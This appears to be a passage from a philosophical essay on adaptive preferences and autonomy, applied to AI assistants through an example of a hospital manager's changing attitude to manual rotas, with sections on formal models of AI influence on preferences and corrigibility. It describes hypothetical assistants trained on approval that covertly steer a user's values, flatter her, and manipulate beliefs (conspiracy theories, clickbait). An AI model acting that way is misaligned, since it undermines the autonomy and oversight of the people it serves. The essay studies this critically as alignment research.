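People who change someone's life often predict that she will later thank them. Gerald Dworkin thought parents could justify some restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see them as wise. Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that such a prediction is never enough by itself to justify the change, even if the later gratitude is reasonable and well informed.

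Her most striking example is a supposedly true story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he was still wrong to break the boy's legs.

John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, and thought the patient's later approval would be irrelevant. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses this approval too quickly. Piano lessons also help cause the love of music that makes a child grateful for them, and every value has some cause. Gratitude counts for more when the grateful person can give reasons for it beyond the fact that the treatment worked.

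Howard compares the attitudes that would follow from each option, because she thinks it is a mistake to look at only one future. An action has support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Often the comparison doesn't settle the matter. A deaf child might grow up glad to have had cochlear implants, or equally glad not to have had them, so the parents must decide on other grounds. The comparison does help in the clown's case. He would also have been glad if his legs had not been broken, and nobody would have had reason to doubt that gladness. His gladness after they were broken is more doubtful, because he had fewer options and might only have been coping. Howard takes this doubt from Elster's account of adaptation.

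Gratitude for a change is weak evidence that the change was good when the change itself produces the gratitude. Suppose that a change is equally likely to be good or bad, that 95% of people come to approve of a good change, and that 90% come to approve of a bad one because it alters what they care about. A person's approval then raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to only about 51%. If just 30% of people approved of bad changes, approval would raise it to 76%. Regret is more informative. With the original figures, it would lower the probability to about 33%.

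A change can also make its own results good for a person, even if the change itself was not good for her. Suppose the manager would have grown to love doing rotas by hand, and rated her job at 9, if the hospital had kept them. Instead the hospital drops manual rotas, and she becomes indifferent to them. She now rates working with the assistant at 6 and would rate going back to manual rotas at 3, so it would be a mistake to force them on her now. But before the change, keeping manual rotas would have been better for her, by 9 to 6.

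Philosophers who make this argument think it holds on the main accounts of well-being. It requires comparing how well the manager's life goes under two different sets of values, which is not always possible. But it explains how her contentment can be a good reason to leave her alone without being a good reason to change the next manager in the same way.

### The tests applied to the four managers

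The table gives the likeliest answer for each version of the rota example. "Yes" means that the manager's indifference passes.

| Test | 1, unnoticed adjustment | 2, learning | 3, deliberate resignation | 4, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want to have this attitude, if someone asks? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is she wholehearted about it? | yes | yes | perhaps not | yes |
| Does it fit her other values? | yes | yes | yes | perhaps not |
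| Would it survive full information? | probably | yes | yes | perhaps not |
| Would she endorse it after considering how it arose? | unclear | yes | yes | perhaps not |
| Is she glad afterwards? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Would she have regretted keeping manual rotas? | no | yes | no | no |

Asking the manager whether she approves of her preference, now or afterwards, does not distinguish the versions. Testing whether she is wholehearted does distinguish them, but gives the wrong result. The manager in version 3 knows what she gave up and may fail the test because she still feels some regret, while the manager who never noticed passes because she feels no conflict.

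The coherence and full-information tests can both count against the preference in version 4, depending on how deep the steering went. If the assistant only hid things from the manager, such as how much she used to enjoy the work, a fair account would undo the effect, but if it changed her tastes and values, the facts might make no difference. Neither test counts much against the preference in version 1, because the manager there has no false belief to correct and her other values give her no reason to want something impossible.

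Howard's comparison does better, because it separates the manager who learned something from the other three. If they had all kept manual rotas, the manager in version 2 would have been bored and sorry, while the others would still have cared about the work and been glad to keep it. But the comparison cannot tell deliberate resignation from steering without examining how the manager's attitude formed. It also depends on a future that never happened, which a hospital could estimate by asking managers of similar wards that had kept manual rotas, if it could find any.

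### Reflecting with the assistant's help

All of these tests are harder to trust if the manager uses the same assistant to help her reflect. Suppose she asks it whether she ought to care more about rotas. In version 4, it will tend to give an answer she likes. It might offer reasons that quiet her remaining doubts, explain how well her attitude fits her other aims, and list true facts about how long manual rotas take. She would then be more wholehearted, more coherent and apparently better informed, but no more likely to have reached her attitude independently.

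If she became suspicious and asked the assistant whether its advice had been fair, she would only add another level to the series that Watson complained about, and the assistant would be helping her at every level.

In version 1 the same conversation could help her. That assistant never steered her, and it may have kept her old messages, including one that called the rotas the part of her job she would least like to give up. But she can't tell from the conversation alone which version she is in. She would learn more from evidence that the assistant didn't select, such as a note she wrote before handing over the rotas or a talk with a colleague who still does hers by hand. A different assistant may be less independent than it looks if its developers also trained it on people's approval.

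She could still ask her own assistant for the best case for taking the rotas back, since who supplies a reason doesn't affect whether it is good. But if the case did not convince her, she would not know whether it was weak or whether she had lost the values that would have made it persuasive.

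## Tests that ask how the preference was formed

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has thought carefully about her life and values other things more. The dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers who, without her knowledge, give her the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves the work as much, and wholeheartedly approves of her own priorities.

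Like the hypnotised man, Beth passes any endorsement test based only on her present state of mind. If Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, as Mele thinks, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values. Content tests have a similar problem. If everyone around a woman has taught her to put herself last, she may go hungry so that her husband can overeat. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that another woman might do the same out of love, in a society that doesn't expect it. He thinks only the first woman lacks autonomy, although both want the same thing.

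But Ann's values have outside causes too, so a historical test has to separate the causes that undermine autonomy from those that don't.

### Ruling out certain influences

Gerald Dworkin's condition, which he called procedural independence, is that nobody has subverted the person's ability to reflect on her desires. Natalie Stoljar, in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), lists hypnotic suggestion, manipulation and coercive persuasion as his main examples. Beth fails this test. Someone with an ordinary education can pass it even though she didn't choose her teachers, since good teaching usually strengthens a child's ability to reflect.

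The manager in version 4 fails if her assistant's steering was manipulation. The manager in version 1 passes because nobody bypassed her judgement.

Enoch objects that a list of forbidden influences doesn't explain why those influences belong on it. Stoljar adds that nobody can draw up the list without making moral judgements. A robber's threat and a bad job market can each leave a person with only one tolerable option. We need a view about how people may treat each other to call the first a forced choice and the second merely a hard one. We also need such a view to decide whether an assistant that always describes manual control as a burden is manipulating the manager or just doing what every salesman does.

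### Would she have resisted?

John Christman proposed a test that relies more on the person's own view of how her desire developed. He started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories and, as Quante explains in *Autonomous by default* (2012), added the history of how a person acquired her beliefs and desires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original conditions. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

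1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. factors that inhibit self-reflection do not account for her lack of resistance;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth would surely have resisted the brainwashers. The manager in version 2 had nothing to resist, because she tried the work and found it dull. It is harder to say whether the manager in version 1 would have resisted. If she had noticed that she was losing interest in rotas, she might have tried to keep that interest, or she might have been content to lose it.

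Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, acknowledges two problems. First, irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done in an imagined situation. (The manager might have resisted on a Monday and not on a Friday.) Second, people can hate how they acquired something they love. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used.

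Christman's later version handles the pianist's case better. A person now fails the test if reflecting on a trait in light of her life story would alienate her from it. *The Politics of Persons*, a review of his 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his definition of alienation as "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". The pianist can pass this test even if he resents his teacher, as long as he doesn't want to give up the piano.

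However, this revision makes it easier for the results of successful brainwashing to pass the test. The original conditions concerned whether Beth would have resisted while her values were being changed, when she still had her old ones, whereas the later conditions concern how she would feel about the change now. If someone told her the whole story, she might be furious with the dean and still not want her old values back, because she now thinks philosophy matters more than the things she used to care about. Christman does require that her reflection not be distorted by factors such as manipulation or a lack of exposure to alternatives. This excludes Beth if the brainwashers damaged her reasoning, but perhaps not if they changed only her values.

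Upbringing raises the same difficulty, even without brainwashing. Stoljar considers girls brought up to want a traditional domestic role. If they learned exactly how they came to want it, they would probably think their mothers were right to teach them. They would feel no alienation, so they would pass Christman's test. The fox also passes. He was in conflict while he wanted grapes he couldn't reach, and giving up the desire ended the conflict, so his adapted preference looks more autonomous than his original one. The manager in version 1 passes in the same way.

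### Adapting to an accident and to captivity

Christman returns to adaptation in his chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, where he compares four women. Abby, a keen runner, loses the use of her legs in a car accident at 25. She despairs for a time, then becomes an accomplished short-story writer. Bernice has a similar accident but never adjusts to it, drinks, and drives away her friends. Kaew leaves Thailand for what she thinks is a factory job in Japan, and her employers force her into prostitution to pay off a debt. She clears the debt after four years but stays on, becomes a manager of the bar, and helps to traffic other women. Irina is in similar captivity and never stops looking for a way out.

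After their accidents, Abby seems to have recovered her autonomy by adapting, while Bernice seems to have lost some of hers by refusing to adapt. In captivity, Kaew seems to have lost her autonomy by adapting, while Irina keeps some of hers by refusing. Captivity is an injustice and the accidents were nobody's fault, but Christman thinks this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Kaew and Irina suffer the same injustice and respond to it differently.

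Christman suggests that an autonomous person acts on a view of herself that she can accept as worth living by, and that acting on it gives her further reason to go on. Abby can see herself as a writer, and Irina can see herself as a survivor, even while she does work she loathes. Bernice has no such view of herself. Kaew's case depends on details that the story omits. If she sees herself as a resilient woman supporting her family, and meets the other conditions, Christman would not deny that she is autonomous. He would deny it if she accepted the work because she thought she was worth nothing.

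The verdict on Bernice seems harsh, since a person can see her situation clearly and hate it. The test is also of little use for judging small changes. All four managers pass because they can think of themselves as competent people who delegate routine work. A manager would fail only if rotas had been so central to her idea of herself that she could no longer respect the job she was doing.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

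Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, repaired Elster's argument by attributing the problem to covert influence, meaning influence of which the person is necessarily unaware. The word "necessarily" matters because many harmless influences go unnoticed. Stoljar describes an example from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, in which a widow gradually stops wanting to share her life with her late husband and begins to want a new one. She may never notice the change, but if a friend pointed it out, she could agree and carry on, so the influence doesn't depend on her ignorance. By contrast, Colburn discusses advertising that relies on an unconscious association too silly to withstand scrutiny. If a man buys a car because some part of him thinks it will make him irresistible, he can't easily go on wanting it for that reason once he has said so aloud.

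Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for a preference to be independent and leaves open whether it is sufficient. Presumably it isn't, since the dean could have changed Beth's priorities by openly threatening her. Colburn also discusses a person who tries to change her own desires, fails, and lets an expert in covert techniques change them for her. She doesn't know how the expert will do it, but her decision to let him was open, and Colburn thinks that decision is what matters for character planning. So the manager could choose to be steered by telling the assistant that she wants to stop fretting about rotas and doesn't want to know how it gets her to stop.

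Colburn meant his test to show what is wrong with adaptive preferences, but version 1 may pass it. The teenager who gave up on professional football can admit without embarrassment that she was never going to be good enough. The manager might admit just as easily that she stopped wanting to draw up rotas when it became impossible. If so, her indifference doesn't depend on ignorance. It would if she had been telling herself that she always found the work tedious, and would miss it again if she remembered that she hadn't.

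In version 4, the assistant's framing would probably persuade the manager much less if she knew that the assistant had learned to talk that way because she approved. It might still persuade her somewhat, because doing a rota by hand does take her four hours.

### Preferences shaped by injustice

Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word about one's own affairs, and nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments. People with adaptive preferences still have sovereignty. The manager with the obedient assistant also has it, because she decides what happens in all four versions, so if she has lost anything, it is nonalienation.

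Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person who holds it shaped it "in the appropriate way". Aesop's fox loses no autonomy when he stops wanting the grapes, because nobody wronged him. If the grapes had been his by right and Aesop had taken them away, the same change in preference would not be fully autonomous. Enoch does think there is something irrational about the fox even in the original fable, because he stops wanting the grapes to avoid the pain of wanting them, not because of anything about the grapes. This is like trying to believe that the number of stars is even because you would be paid for believing it. But Enoch doesn't think this sort of irrationality makes a preference less autonomous.

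The words "in the appropriate way" exclude accidental connections. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man up for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. The kidnapping is part of how he came to love it, but Enoch thinks the love is still the man's own. Enoch admits he can't state a general rule for such cases. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious the injustice was, and the more it contributed to the preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

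*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) offers two counterexamples. In the first, a gay man who prides himself on self-reliance lives in a violently homophobic society. He can't change that society alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to value working with others for its own sake. Oppression directly shaped this preference, yet it seems to be his own. In the second, a society believes that boys have innate wisdom and never corrects them, while it brings up girls with ordinary discipline. The girls come to value these restraints and end up with better characters than the boys. The belief that led to this treatment is unjust to the girls, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their good values are any less their own.

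He also suspects that Enoch's proposal is circular. A society might train people to want exactly what it will give them. Whether that society is unjust depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are really people's own, but under Enoch's test, whether the preferences are their own depends on whether the society is unjust.

The same difficulty affects version 4. Enoch says that the injustice can't consist in the loss of autonomy that it is supposed to explain. To show that the steering made the manager less autonomous, one would first have to show that it wronged her in some other way, for instance because the developers had promised neutral advice. Version 1 depends even more on facts outside the manager's mind. A hospital is normally entitled to reorganise its rotas, so she passes the test. But if it had broken a written agreement to keep the manual system, she would fail, though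 her preference would have changed in the same way.

Pettigrew has since proposed an alternative in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He judges preferences formed under unjust pressure by how much room the process left the person to make up her own mind, and whether she had what she needed to do so, such as access to other ways of thinking. In his example, Holt never wanted children but has one because a partner and a society that punishes childlessness insist on it. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay attention to what parenthood is like, and games that used to seem dull and repetitive come to look like a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, although the pressure that led to the first was unjust. He contrasts Holt with someone who becomes selfless because her family punished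 her whenever she wanted anything for herself.

Version 2 meets this standard most clearly, because the manager changed her mind by paying attention to the work. In version 1, she changed it after she had stopped doing the work.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In 2023, Nora Ammann applied similar ideas to AI in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. In her view, people's values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by the process that produces the change, just as an election can be fair whether or not the best candidate wins. She suggests that legitimacy depends largely on how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can still slow, halt or redirect it.

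In each of her three examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he learns to enjoy the music. He could have given up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

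Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, but leaves Finley's unresolved. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the system served the company's commercial interests, possibly by encouraging compulsive viewing. Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle every case, and calls her account a starting point.

Children are an obvious difficulty, since they don't direct their upbringing and can't stop it. If this made the values they form illegitimate, hardly anyone would have legitimate values. Ammann wants to examine parenting and education for this reason.

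Changes that a person chooses but can't undo are also difficult. One critic compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Someone might have excellent reasons to cross, and be glad afterwards, even though she gave up the power to turn back. Ammann recognizes that this is a strong objection, but she would rather miss some good changes than allow much worse ones. For example, she would not press a button that instantly made everyone peaceful unless people could back out. Another critic raised the opposite problem. Suppose you get a million dollars each time you take a pill that makes you 1% more like a mass murderer. You choose each pill freely and may stop whenever you like, but each one makes you more willing to take the next.

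The demand not to prevent legitimate changes accounts for a loss that the other tests miss. In Ammann's example, someone who reads job applications herself may discover halfway through that she wants a different kind of candidate, but an AI system that efficiently applies her original criteria removes the occasion for that discovery. Similarly, an assistant that keeps spreading night shifts evenly, as the manager first asked, might keep her from finding out that her nurses would much rather have predictable weeks. Her preference would stay the same, so a test that examines only changed preferences would not detect the loss.

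The manager can halt an obedient assistant whenever she likes, so it seems to satisfy half of Ammann's test automatically. But in version 4 she has no reason to halt it unless she realises it is changing her. Halting it would end its influence but wouldn't bring back her interest in rotas.

### The historical tests applied to the four managers

"Yes" in the table means that the manager's indifference passes.

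| Test | 1, unnoticed adjustment | 2, learning | 3, deliberate resignation | 4, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin: has nobody subverted her ability to reflect? | yes | yes | yes | not if the framing was manipulation |
| Christman's first version: would she have let the change happen? | unclear | yes | yes | probably not |
| Christman's later version: would she feel no alienation now? | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
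| Colburn: could the influence have worked in the open? | perhaps | yes | yes | probably not |
| Enoch: is it free of the effects of injustice to her? | yes | yes | yes | not if the steering wronged her |
| Ammann: did she direct the change, or could she have halted it? | doubtful | yes | yes | doubtful |

These tests do better than the endorsement tests because they can all classify steering as a loss of autonomy without classifying learning or deliberate resignation as one. They therefore support the claim that an obedient assistant can reduce its overseer's autonomy, at least in version 4.

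Version 1 is still difficult, because if the manager fails merely for not directing the change, so do the widow and the teenager who lost interest in football. But Ammann's test also concerns whether a person *could* have slowed or halted the change, and the manager may differ from the teenager in this respect. The teenager knew how good she was at football and could have kept playing for fun. The manager could have kept the old system running, but she didn't know she was losing that option. Version 1 is most worrying if the hospital or the assistant could see this and she could not.

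### Would it help if the assistant told her?

Suppose the assistant in version 4 tells the manager that its developers trained it on her approval and that it has been making manual control sound worse than it is. Whether this restores her autonomy depends heavily on when it tells her.

If it tells her at the beginning, she can judge the influence by her existing values. She might ask for neutral descriptions, or turn the assistant off for a month. If she goes ahead anyway, her case becomes much more like version 3, because the influence is no longer covert and she has had a real chance to resist it.

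If the assistant tells her after a year what it did, she may not mind. Enoch allows that a person can make a preference her own in retrospect, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its history and still endorsing it, but her motives for endorsing it must not have the same fault. If the assistant changed only her taste for rotas, she can still judge what it did by her unaltered views about honesty and about her staff, and her "I don't mind" deserves respect. If it altered those views as well, the steering may be the only reason she doesn't mind. Her reasons can help show which happened. It is more reassuring if she says that she now spends the time on the wards, as she has wanted to for years, than if she says that rotas are a burden, which is what the assistant has been telling her.

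Late disclosure helps even less in version 1, where she would learn in December that the old spreadsheet had stopped working with payroll in October. A warning in September that her next instruction would have this effect would have let her decide whether to give it. An obedient assistant doesn't have to volunteer such a warning, so she would have to ask for it in advance.

An assistant trained on its overseer's approval may learn to confess its influence on her in whatever way she finds most charming, or may be unable to tell her how training affected the way it talks to her.

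### Could an overseer get the evidence?

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman grants that a theory built on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The manager in version 1 doesn't know why she stopped caring. If someone asks her why, she will probably think of a sensible reason and believe it.

Some of the evidence is in records that don't depend on her memory. The hospital can find out when the manual system stopped working and whether anyone warned her, which bears on whether she could have halted the change. It can also count how often the assistant described manual control as a burden. Enoch's test requires a judgement about whether anyone wronged her, and her contract and the vendor's promises might be enough to decide that.

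Showing that the assistant's messages changed her mind is much harder, because she might have lost interest anyway. To estimate their effect, the hospital could randomly give some managers an assistant that describes both options neutrally, and ask all the managers about rotas before and after. Suppose 30 out of 100 managers lose interest with the neutral assistant and 60 out of 100 with the other one. If the steering never kept anyone interested who would otherwise have lost interest, it explains about half of the 60 cases. A manager among those 60 would then know there is a roughly even chance that she would still care about rotas if the assistant had described them fairly.

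## Mathematical models in which an AI's actions change preferences

A hospital that ran this trial would learn how often the assistant changed what managers wanted, but it would still have to decide whether to judge the assistant by what they wanted before or after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which designers have to make that choice explicitly.

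They begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Even a perfectly obedient assistant has to disobey one of these instructions. Now suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

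### Preferences as part of the state

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function, R, which never changes, gives each step a score. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score.

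Carroll and colleagues let it change. They write R_θ for the person's reward function, where θ stands for her cognitive state, meaning anything about her that affects how she would rate what the AI does. Each action now affects both the world and the person:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The manager can therefore score the same step one way today and another way in December.

θ includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them. As a result, the model doesn't distinguish a manager who has discovered that rotas are dull from one whom the assistant has worn down. Each has simply moved from one θ to another.

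Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways her reward function could develop, compared with inaction. This definition doesn't depend on intentions, which is an advantage in version 1. The assistant there never tried to change the manager, but by this definition it influenced her, because if it had sat idle, the hospital would not have reorganised itself around it and she would presumably still want to draw up rotas. Carroll and colleagues admit that in practice it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" would amount to.

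### Initial, current and final preferences

A designer has to decide which of a person's preferences to use in computing the total score. The obvious candidates are her initial preferences, her current preferences at each step, and her final preferences.

In another of the paper's examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before he becomes one, he scores this at −100 each time. Afterwards he scores it at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. Taking inaction as worth 0, the totals over three steps are:

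| Policy | By initial preferences | By current preferences | By final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show him conspiracy theories every time | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rota example works in the same way. Suppose the assistant in version 4 can either leave the manager's wishes alone or reshape them. Leaving them alone scores 0 a month, both by her old preferences and by the new ones it could give her. Reshaping them scores −2 a month by the old preferences and +5 by the new. Over a year:

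- By her initial preferences, reshaping scores −24, so the assistant should leave her alone.
- By her final preferences, reshaping scores +60, so it should reshape her wishes.
- By her current preferences, the answer depends on how long the change takes. If it takes three months, reshaping scores 3 × −2 + 9 × 5 = +39 and is the better policy. If it takes nine months, the total is −18 + 15 = −3, and the assistant should leave her alone.

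Scoring by final preferences gives an AI the most freedom to steer, since the manager's earlier objections stop counting once she drops them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots comes closest to this. People compare finished answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer, so the model can score higher by winning them over before they judge, for instance with flattery. Recommender systems that maximise clicks come closest to scoring by current preferences. Both comparisons simplify how the training works.

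Final-preference scoring is a formal version of asking whether the manager is glad afterwards. Initial-preference scoring resembles Christman's original test, because it evaluates the change using the preferences she had before it. Current-preference scoring doesn't resemble any of the tests of autonomy. It measures how well people's wants are satisfied, whatever those wants are, and Elster criticised utilitarians for doing this.

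An AI that is scored only by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change what that person wants. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the AI should, by that standard, keep showing him conspiracy theories and convert him back if he stops believing them. Asking him for his preferences again every so often might not help, since he would just ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in", and it is an extreme case of what Ammann had in mind when she said that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes.

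An AI may have to change someone's preferences to satisfy the ones he started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it and score every further step at −10. To satisfy his initial preferences, the assistant should get him started and never let him stop.

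Limiting how far ahead the AI plans can remove its incentive to change a person's preferences, but it can also make the AI ignore delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the AI can change the person once, predictably and permanently, scoring by current preferences favours the change if the AI plans far enough ahead and the average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it. In the rota example, reshaping that takes nine months scores worse than no reshaping over a year but better over thirteen months, by −18 + 20 = +2. Clickbait shows the problem with planning only one step ahead. It raises a user's score today and damages their trust later, so an AI that considers only today has no reason to avoid it.

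Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring in all. Four of the others have these weaknesses:

| Way of scoring | Main weakness | Closest philosophical test |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences she would have had if the AI had done nothing | gives up on helping her improve on them | historical: what would she want without this influence? |
| By current preferences, with any influence on them forbidden | may leave the AI almost nothing it can do | Dworkin's procedural independence, made much stricter |
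| By current preferences, looking only one step ahead | allows clickbait and limits what the AI can achieve | none |
| By one set of preferences that the designers think correct | the designers have to choose it | full information, or a content test, depending on how they choose |

### Giving every possible self a veto

The remaining proposal is more cautious. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is no worse than inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have:

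E_θ(policy) ≥ E_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here E_θ is the expected total score under preferences θ. If several policies pass, the designer chooses one that no other passing policy improves on, meaning that no other is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one.

Suppose leaving the manager's wishes alone is equivalent to inaction. Reshaping them then fails because it scores −2 by her old preferences, however much her later self would enjoy the result. Leaving them alone passes. If the assistant could also offer her a trial month worth 1 by her old preferences and 2 by the new, that would pass too and be better than inaction. So the criterion allows an AI to influence people, as long as nobody they might become would object. It resembles Howard's comparison of the attitudes that would follow from each option, except that it requires all of those attitudes to agree.

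Unfortunately, policies other than inaction will seldom pass this test. Inaction always passes because it is compared with itself, but any other policy has to be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences. If a policy had a 90% chance of satisfying any one set, independently of the rest, it would have only about a 12% chance of satisfying twenty. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

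Some of these vetoes also belong to people who will probably never exist, because the model includes every state of mind that some policy could produce, even if only brainwashing could produce it. If the assistant could turn the manager into someone who hates all software, that hypothetical manager could stop it from drawing up next month's rota. A designer could disregard her only by deciding in advance which changes are illegitimate, and Carroll and colleagues designed the criterion to avoid that decision.

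The criterion can also rule out learning. Judged by her original values, the manager in version 2 lost a little every month she used the assistant. That loss would have been enough to rule out the assistant's help, even though the help was how she found out that the task bored her.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful policy passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. But they don't conclude that acceptable help is impossible. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

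### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a system following such a cautious criterion would often do nothing in practice. They would instead let the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints on how it changes her.

They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The layers can conflict, as when someone works longer hours to support his family and then hardly sees them. The constraint they call inner coherence limits the total amount of conflict:

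D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε

D_t measures how much the layers' recommended actions differ at time t. γ is at most 1 and lets designers give less weight to the distant future, and ε is the most conflict they will tolerate.

This constraint is close to Friedman's and Ekstrom's idea that a person's desires should fit together, and steering can satisfy it. Suppose the manager is torn between having free evenings and knowing what happens on her wards, so that D is 1 every month. With γ set to 1, the conflict adds up to 12 over a year if the assistant leaves her alone, but only 3 if it talks her out of caring about the wards within three months. If ε is 6, the constraint forbids leaving her alone and permits the steering. Kanwal and Tran describe ε as a limit on the conflict that the system induces, but their formula also counts conflict she would have had without the system.

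Their second constraint, reflective endorsement, looks back from the end of the process:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

τ is everything that happened, and θ_T is the person's final preferences. D_refl is high if, judging by those preferences, she would rather have had some readily available alternative.

### Can endorsement at the end detect adaptation?

Checking whether people endorse the result at the end can detect a change they regret. The man who became a poet hates the result, so his assistant fails this test. But people who adapt usually end up content. If the assistant reshapes the manager's wishes, she scores the result at +5 and being left alone at 0. If it leaves her alone, she scores that at 0 and reshaping at −2. She approves of whichever policy the assistant follows, so her approval can't show which one was better.

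The manager in version 1 has even less chance of objecting, because the constraint compares what happened with readily available alternatives, and by the end of the year manual rotas are no longer among them.

Frankfurt's test has a similar weakness, since it also relies only on the judgment of the person who comes out of the process. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. The manager could then object in January, while she still minded. But designers would have to decide how much weight to give her objection. If it were decisive, she would have the same veto as under Carroll and colleagues' criterion. If they averaged it with her later approval, nine contented months could easily outweigh three unhappy ones.

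Some of the other constraints could rule out changes that endorsement allows. Bounded influence limits how far a person's preferences may differ from what they would have been under a baseline policy, both at any one time and in total. Suppose the manager's interest in rotas would have stayed at 8 out of 10, and the assistant lowers it by half a point a month. If the gap may never exceed 3, the assistant reaches the limit after six months, because the gap is measured from the baseline of 8 rather than the previous month's level.

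This is a kind of historical test, but it measures only the size of a change, not how it came about. A manager who learned that rotas were dull could show the same gap. Designers also have to choose the baseline, which might be a human tutor for a teaching system or a human clerk for the rota assistant. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's preferences are already leading to harm, as in addiction.

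Epistemic integrity requires that a system not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate, on average, if her preferences depend on them. This requirement is related to the full-information tests but weaker. The last constraint, which Kanwal and Tran explain without giving a formula, is that a system should preserve a person's options when it is uncertain what she wants. This constraint would help most in version 1, because an assistant unsure whether the manager would want her rotas back would have a reason to keep the old system working. It protects freedom more directly than autonomy, so it is closest to Oshana's view that autonomy requires real options.

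### Standards based on the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with the user's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. For instance, a rota assistant might have to describe manual and automatic rotas even-handedly and give warning before making either impossible.

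These standards would still apply after the manager stopped caring, and the nurses would have had a say in them. Dworkin's test of procedural independence requires a view of how an assistant may treat people, and the standards would also supply that. But agreeing on them is a political task, and the people who negotiate them may already have adapted to AI systems.

### A penalty for changing the overseer's values

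In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed a formula for corrigibility. He noticed that an AI which cared only about increasing its overseer's power would have no objection to brainwashing her, provided she ended up more powerful. He therefore multiplied two quantities:

corrigibility = gain in the overseer's power × similarity between her values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing

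Similarity is 1 when the values are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Suppose the rota assistant could increase the manager's power by 10 without affecting her values, or by 15 while changing them enough to reduce the similarity to 0.5. The first policy scores 10 and the second scores 7.5 (15 × 0.5), so the assistant should choose the first and leave her values alone.

Like bounded influence, the penalty resembles a historical test, but one that penalizes the assistant's influence whether it is good or bad. Harms himself called it a bad choice because it would discourage an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy with them.

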